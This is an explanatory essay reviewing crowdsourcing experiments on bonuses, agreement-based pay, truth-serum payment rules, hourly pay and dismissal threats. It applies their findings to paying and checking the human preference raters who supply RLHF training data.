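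Some methods have a requester learn the right bonus by trying several on the same raters. If raters judge each bonus against the last one, they will put in more effort for 16 cents after 4 cents than after 32, and the requester will misjudge what a steady 16 cents would achieve. Using separate raters for each bonus avoids this problem but requires more raters.

### When a bonus improves quality

*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) varied the size of the bonus and the rule for earning it. In the first experiment, 1,000 workers proofread articles of 500 to 700 words with 20 planted typos. The base pay was 50 cents, and some workers could earn another dollar by finding 75% of the typos that other workers found. To them, this must have looked much like pay for agreement, though people rarely disagree about what counts as a typo.

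Workers offered the bonus found 1.3 more typos on average than those who weren't. Paying everyone the extra dollar regardless of quality worked about as well, but cost $1.50 per worker instead of 97 cents.

In further experiments on the same task, a target of 25% worked about as well as 75%, while a target of 100% was not clearly better than no bonus. A 5-cent bonus made no difference, but larger ones helped. Across the range, workers found 1.4 more typos for each extra dollar, though the gains shrank as the bonus grew. Ho and colleagues think these shrinking gains explain why Yin and colleagues saw no effect of bonus size, since even the smallest bonus in Yin's study was four times the base pay and may already have drawn out all the effort workers were willing to make.

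Liu and Chen's model of agreement pay predicts a different pattern when effort costs are evenly spread and raters who don't read still do better than chance. Some raters respond to even a small bonus, and each increase persuades more additional raters than the last. The proofreading results don't refute this prediction. In the model, the response steepens because raters' effort makes each other's effort more profitable, whereas careless colleagues could only make the proofreaders' target easier to reach.

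Still, workers did not respond to a bonus of 5 cents, which is a warning to a requester who plans to start low and work upwards. Ho and colleagues also cite an experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini in which students did worse on IQ questions with a very small bonus than with none.

A bonus can also change how people do work that it doesn't cover. In Yin, Chen and Sun (2014), *Monetary Interventions in Crowdsourcing Task Switching*, 1,268 workers each did 96 quick tasks, naming either a word or the colour of its letters. In some sequences, a few tasks offered an extra 2 cents for a correct answer within one second. Workers answered those tasks faster without losing accuracy. They also answered the other tasks faster, but slightly less accurately. The experiment varied whether and where bonuses appeared, not their size. The results suggest that a bonus with a time limit on some comparisons may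 lead raters to hurry through all of them.

### Tasks that respond to effort

Ho and colleagues tried the $1 bonus on three other tasks, this time for reaching a set level of accuracy.

| Task | Workers | Did the bonus help? | Did workers who took longer do better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | 1,000 | Yes | Yes, by 0.42 typos per minute |
| Judging whether two pictures are identical | 800 invited | Yes | Yes, by 0.17 correct answers per minute |
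| Transcribing handwriting | 220 | No | No |
| Transcribing accented speech | 400 | No | No |

The researchers call a task *effort-responsive* if people can do it better by trying harder. Workers without a bonus already transcribed 95.2% of the handwriting correctly, so they had little room to improve. They got only 75.4% of the speech right, but none of the bonus targets tested raised that figure. Workers probably couldn't make out any more of the speech by listening again.

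The researchers recommend that requesters run a small pilot at a fixed rate of pay before offering a bonus, to check whether workers who take longer produce better work. If they don't, a bonus for quality is unlikely to help. In terms of Liu and Chen's model, the pilot is a rough check that a rater's accuracy with effort (P_H) is higher than their accuracy without it (P_L). As the gap approaches zero, the bonus needed for full effort grows without limit.

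The test isn't conclusive, because workers who take longer may be more able or more conscientious to begin with, and four tasks are a small sample to generalise from.

Preference comparisons probably include every case in the table. If one response ignores the prompt, a glance is enough, as it was for most of the handwriting. If two responses are about equally good, more reading may improve accuracy as little as replaying the audio did. A bonus should help most with comparisons in between, such as when the more polished response contains an error that a skimming rater would miss.

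Running the test on preference labels requires a measure of their quality. A requester could use pairs on which several experts agree, but most of these would be easy. They could also show pairs twice and see whether slower raters repeat their choices more often, but a rater can be quick and consistent by always picking the longer response. Agreement with other raters is the cheapest measure, but the requester must compare fast and slow raters on the same pairs. Close pairs take longer to judge and divide opinion, so across a whole dataset the slowest labels could match other raters' labels least often even if taking more time always helped.

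### Bonuses for agreement

Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) compared fourteen ways of motivating workers who classified the content of websites. Four of them rewarded good work or punished bad work, judged against either correct answers or other workers' answers. The bonuses were only 3 cents on a base of 30, and the experiment varied the rule and its description, not the amount. Ho and colleagues report that, of the four, only the punishment for disagreeing with other workers clearly beat the control group.

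In theory, an equal reward for agreeing should have worked just as well. People may mind losing money more than they enjoy gaining it, which would also fit the stronger reaction to falling bonuses in Yin and colleagues' experiment. But the result may also be due to chance, since testing fourteen useless schemes separately at the 5% level would produce at least one apparent success about half the time.

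A study by Harris (2011) points the other way. Workers rated how well job applications fitted a job description, on a scale from 1 to 5, and earned or lost money depending on whether they agreed with a human resources expert. *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* (Faltings, Pu and colleagues, 2014) reports that tying pay to the expert's judgment made the ratings more accurate, and that rewards worked better than punishments. Judging job applications is closer to a preference comparison than classifying websites is, but Harris paid workers for agreeing with an expert, not with each other.

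Huang and Fu (2013) tested output agreement more directly by having workers count the nouns in a list of 30 English words and paying them a bonus if they matched one other worker, chosen at random. Faltings and colleagues report that this bonus improved accuracy more than a bonus for matching a known correct answer did. Counting is a favourable case for output agreement because careless workers are unlikely to arrive at the same wrong number.

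Faltings and colleagues gave some workers a wrong number that they could agree on. Up to 100 workers in each condition counted the cameras, phones and binoculars in a photograph of a crowd. The correct count was 34. Some workers first read that such pictures contained 60 devices on average, others read that the average was 34, and the rest got no hint.

The researchers kept the total expected payment at about 5 cents and varied the rule for earning it. Under plain agreement, workers earned a 4-cent bonus if their count was within one of another worker's. Under a simplified peer truth serum, which pays more for matching on a less common answer, they earned 1 cent for a match near the hinted number and 6 cents for a match anywhere else. The table shows the difference between the workers' average count and the right answer, and includes an additional group that earned only 1 cent.

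| Payment | No hint | Hint of 60 | Hint of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cents, no bonus | 1.1 | 5.6 | 2.9 |
| 1 cent, no bonus | 0.1 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 1 cent, plus a bonus for a "reasonable count" | 2.3 | 6.7 | 9.1 |
| 1 cent, plus a bonus for plain agreement | 0.3 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| 1 cent, plus the peer truth serum | – | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Bayesian truth serum | 7.2 | 11.7 | 8.2 |

With the misleading hint, the peer truth serum cut the error from 5.6 to 0.8. Plain agreement cut it to 3.3, a difference that could easily be chance. Workers who earned one cent and no bonus had an error of 2.8, and only the peer truth serum improved on that. The researchers doubt that the lower base pay explains their results, but they don't offer another reason why workers who earned less were more accurate.

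The misleading hint also favored the peer truth serum, because a rule that pays more for answers away from 60 steers people away from the error. With the correct hint, the same rule paid more for answers away from the truth, yet the average count was still about as accurate as without a bonus. That result is reassuring, but a worker who wants to avoid 34 must find another number that someone else will also give. Preference raters have only two answers, so if a requester announced that matches on the less popular response paid six times as much, raters would know which label to coordinate on.

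The Bayesian truth serum asks workers to predict other people's answers as well as give their own. It produced the largest errors both with no hint and with the misleading hint, and the share of workers who found the task difficult rose from 9% to 28.5%. The explanation given to workers came from Shaw, Horton and Chen's experiment, where it seems to have helped. The rule also had some success in John, Loewenstein and Prelec's (2012) anonymous survey of psychologists, who admitted to more questionable research practices under it. Psychologists may find the rule easier to follow than workers paid a few cents to count cameras.

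Radanovic and colleagues later tested a version of the peer truth serum that uses responses from other tasks to calculate how common each answer is, so the requester doesn't have to announce it. They report that the results supported their theory.

### Players who settled on one answer

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) studied people who were paid for agreement over many rounds. In each round, every player in a small group secretly received a packet of either M&M's or gummy bears and told a clown which it was. The whole group got its sweets from one house. Half of the houses gave out M&M's 20% of the time and the other half 70% of the time, so a player's own packet was a clue to what the others had. After each round, players saw a summary of what the others had claimed. Each group stayed together for 20 or 30 rounds, and players earned a bonus equal to their average payment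 per round.

One version, plain peer agreement, paid $1.50 for matching another player chosen at random and 10 cents for failing to match. Honest players would earn 98 cents on average, and nobody could gain by lying if the others were honest. But three players who always made the same claim would earn $1.50 each.

About a third of the players started out honest. By the end, in 36% of the games, all three players always claimed gummy bears, and all three were honest in fewer than 4%. Some said afterwards that they chose gummy bears because these were slightly more common, at 55% of all packets.

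The experiment kept the highest and lowest payments the same and varied the rule for earning them.

| Payment rule | Average if all are honest | Payment if all make the same claim | Games that ended with all honest | Games that ended with all making the same claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching on M&M's pays most | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | About 5% | About 46% on M&M's |
| Matching on either pays the same | $0.98 | $1.50 | Under 4% | 36% on gummy bears |
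| Four players, with a small gain for breaking from a unanimous claim | $0.90 | $0.80 | None | – |
| Four players, with little pay for unanimous claims | $0.50 | $0.15 | None | Under 2% |

The third and fourth rules discouraged unanimous claims but did not make players honest. Both had payment tables with eight entries, and more than half of the players under the third rule seem to have chosen almost at random. Under the fourth rule, players averaged 57 cents, more than they would have earned if everyone had been honest.

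When Gao and colleagues paid people a flat 90 cents per round, two thirds were honest in every round. These people played alone and never saw anyone else's claims, so the flat pay may not be the only reason so many were honest.

The game made dishonesty unusually easy because its instructions stressed that players could claim either kind of sweet. Players also needed no effort to know what they had received, so the experiment can't show whether agreement pay would get people to read. Faltings and colleagues object that a repeated game like this is very different from ordinary crowd work. Their own workers, like the proofreaders, did the task only once, so they could not learn from earlier rounds.

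Preference raters fall somewhere between the two. They choose between two answers again and again, as the players do, but unlike the players they have to work to find out what they think, and the requester needn't show them other people's labels. If the requester reported after every label whether it had earned the bonus, raters would soon learn which habits earned it. They would learn much less from a single weekly total.

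Raters may still learn from each other. In a pilot by Mao and colleagues on Mechanical Turk, workers soon began discussing the task on public forums and comparing their earnings. Mao and colleagues later largely stopped this by asking workers not to discuss the task and banning them from taking part twice. Raters who keep the same job for weeks would have more to discuss.

### Paying by the task or by the minute

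Mao and colleagues compared three forms of pay that didn't depend on quality. Their 356 workers looked at graphs of a star's brightness and marked the dips that a passing planet would cause. The researchers had added artificial dips to some graphs, so they could check the answers. They set the rates so that workers would earn similar amounts per hour.

| Pay | Earnings per hour | Seconds per graph | Share of marks that were correct | Share of dips found |
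|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.31 cents per graph | $5.58 | 21 | 66.0% | 45.4% |
| 1.97 cents per mark | $4.80 | 28 | 63.5% | 48.5% |
| 8 cents per minute | $4.80 | 35 | 71.3% | 49.7% |

Workers paid by the minute spent 62% longer on each graph than those paid by the graph, and were more accurate. They were idle 15% of the time, compared with 10%, but that accounts for only a small part of the extra time. The extra care raised the cost of each graph from 3.3 to 4.6 cents. Workers paid for each mark made about 40% more marks, many of them wrong.

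A requester can therefore get somewhat more careful work by paying by the hour, without checking any answers. Paying per label rewards speed, and an agreement bonus would first have to offset that incentive.

AI companies mostly don't disclose how they pay and check preference raters. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF and writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. He describes companies hiring professional workforces through data suppliers. The buyer and the supplier agree on long, detailed instructions, and the buyer expects to discard a larger share of the early batches than of later ones for poor quality. Some suppliers delivered what they had promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action.

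The checks in this account apply to batches and suppliers, not to individual raters. To pay raters for agreement, a company would need the supplier to pass on the bonus and record who labelled what. A supplier might prefer to dismiss raters whose labels could get a batch rejected.

### The threat of removal

A rater who expects to lose work for disagreeing too often already has a reason to agree. OpenAI applied a similar standard of agreement when it chose raters for InstructGPT.

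Ho and colleagues measured how much the fear of rejection matters on Mechanical Turk. They promised some proofreaders that finding a single typo would be enough to get paid. Among workers offered no bonus, those given this promise found 1.5 fewer typos than those who were not. The fear of rejection improved the work about as much as the $1 bonus, which led workers to find 1.3 more typos.

Liu and Chen assume that the base payment doesn't affect effort because raters get it either way, but these proofreaders evidently weren't sure they would get it. Ho and colleagues suggest that workers also did better when simply given an extra dollar because they then had more to lose. Among workers who could earn the quality bonus, the promise of base pay made no significant difference. If it truly made none, the bonus led workers to find about 2.8 more typos when they felt safe from rejection, but only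 1.3 more when they didn't. Agreement pay may likewise have less effect when raters already fear losing the job.

The same fear can lead conscientious people to stop working. In Mao and colleagues' experiment, about a fifth of the workers said they stopped because they worried about the quality of their work or about rejection.

Suppose that instead of paying a bonus, a requester checks 100 of a rater's labels against other raters' each week and dismisses anyone with fewer than 59 matches. Careful raters match 68% of the time and guessers match half the time, and reading a pair takes effort the rater values at 10 cents. If everyone else reads, a rater who reads every pair has about a 98% chance of keeping the job, compared with 4% for one who only guesses. A rater does best to read about 93 of the 100 pairs if keeping the job is worth $30 to them, and about 74 if it is worth $11. Plain agreement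 pay would cost the requester about $38 in bonuses for the same 100 labels. The threat of dismissal requires no bonus, but it works only if the job is better than what the rater could get elsewhere.

Dismissing raters for disagreement therefore works as a form of agreement pay and has the same weaknesses. Suppose the other raters always choose the longer response, which is better 60% of the time. A rater who reads carefully and is right 80% of the time matches them on only 56% of pairs, and has about a 69% chance of being dismissed in the first week. The others keep their jobs without reading the responses because they agree with each other.

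Threatening to remove raters for low agreement also penalizes unusual tastes. If three quarters of raters always prefer the longer response and a quarter always prefer the shorter one, the minority match a random partner only 25% of the time, so they must hide their preference or leave. The requester soon has only labels from the majority, and the rising agreement rate looks like an improvement in quality. With a bonus, honest raters in the minority earn less but still contribute labels.

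### What a trial with preference raters would need

None of these experiments varied a bonus for agreement on preference labels. The golden-question test on 90 Prolific workers used preference pairs, but it offered everyone the same bonus for matching known answers, rather than for matching other raters' labels.

The older experiments are good evidence that people take more care for a noticeable bonus when care improves the work, but they are a poor guide to how large the bonus should be. An anonymous worker's response to a dollar for a few minutes' proofreading is little help in estimating what a professional rater on a six-week contract would want. All of the experiments also took place before workers could hand the task to a chatbot.

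A trial would have to assign bonuses to whole groups of raters instead of individuals. If a rater with a $3 bonus had partners with no bonus, the partners would mostly guess, and the $3 would have less effect than if everyone had been offered it. Each rater should also see only one bonus level, because Yin and colleagues found that workers react to changes in the bonus.

The researchers would need to compare the labels with experts' answers on pairs that raters couldn't recognise as tests. Agreement between raters wouldn't be a reliable measure, because a group that had switched to choosing the longer response would agree most. In the earlier example with evenly spread costs, raising the bonus from $2 to $3 should increase raters' accuracy from about 65% to 69%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the researchers would need about 1,700 expert-checked labels at each bonus level,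 and more if raters in the same group tended to behave alike.
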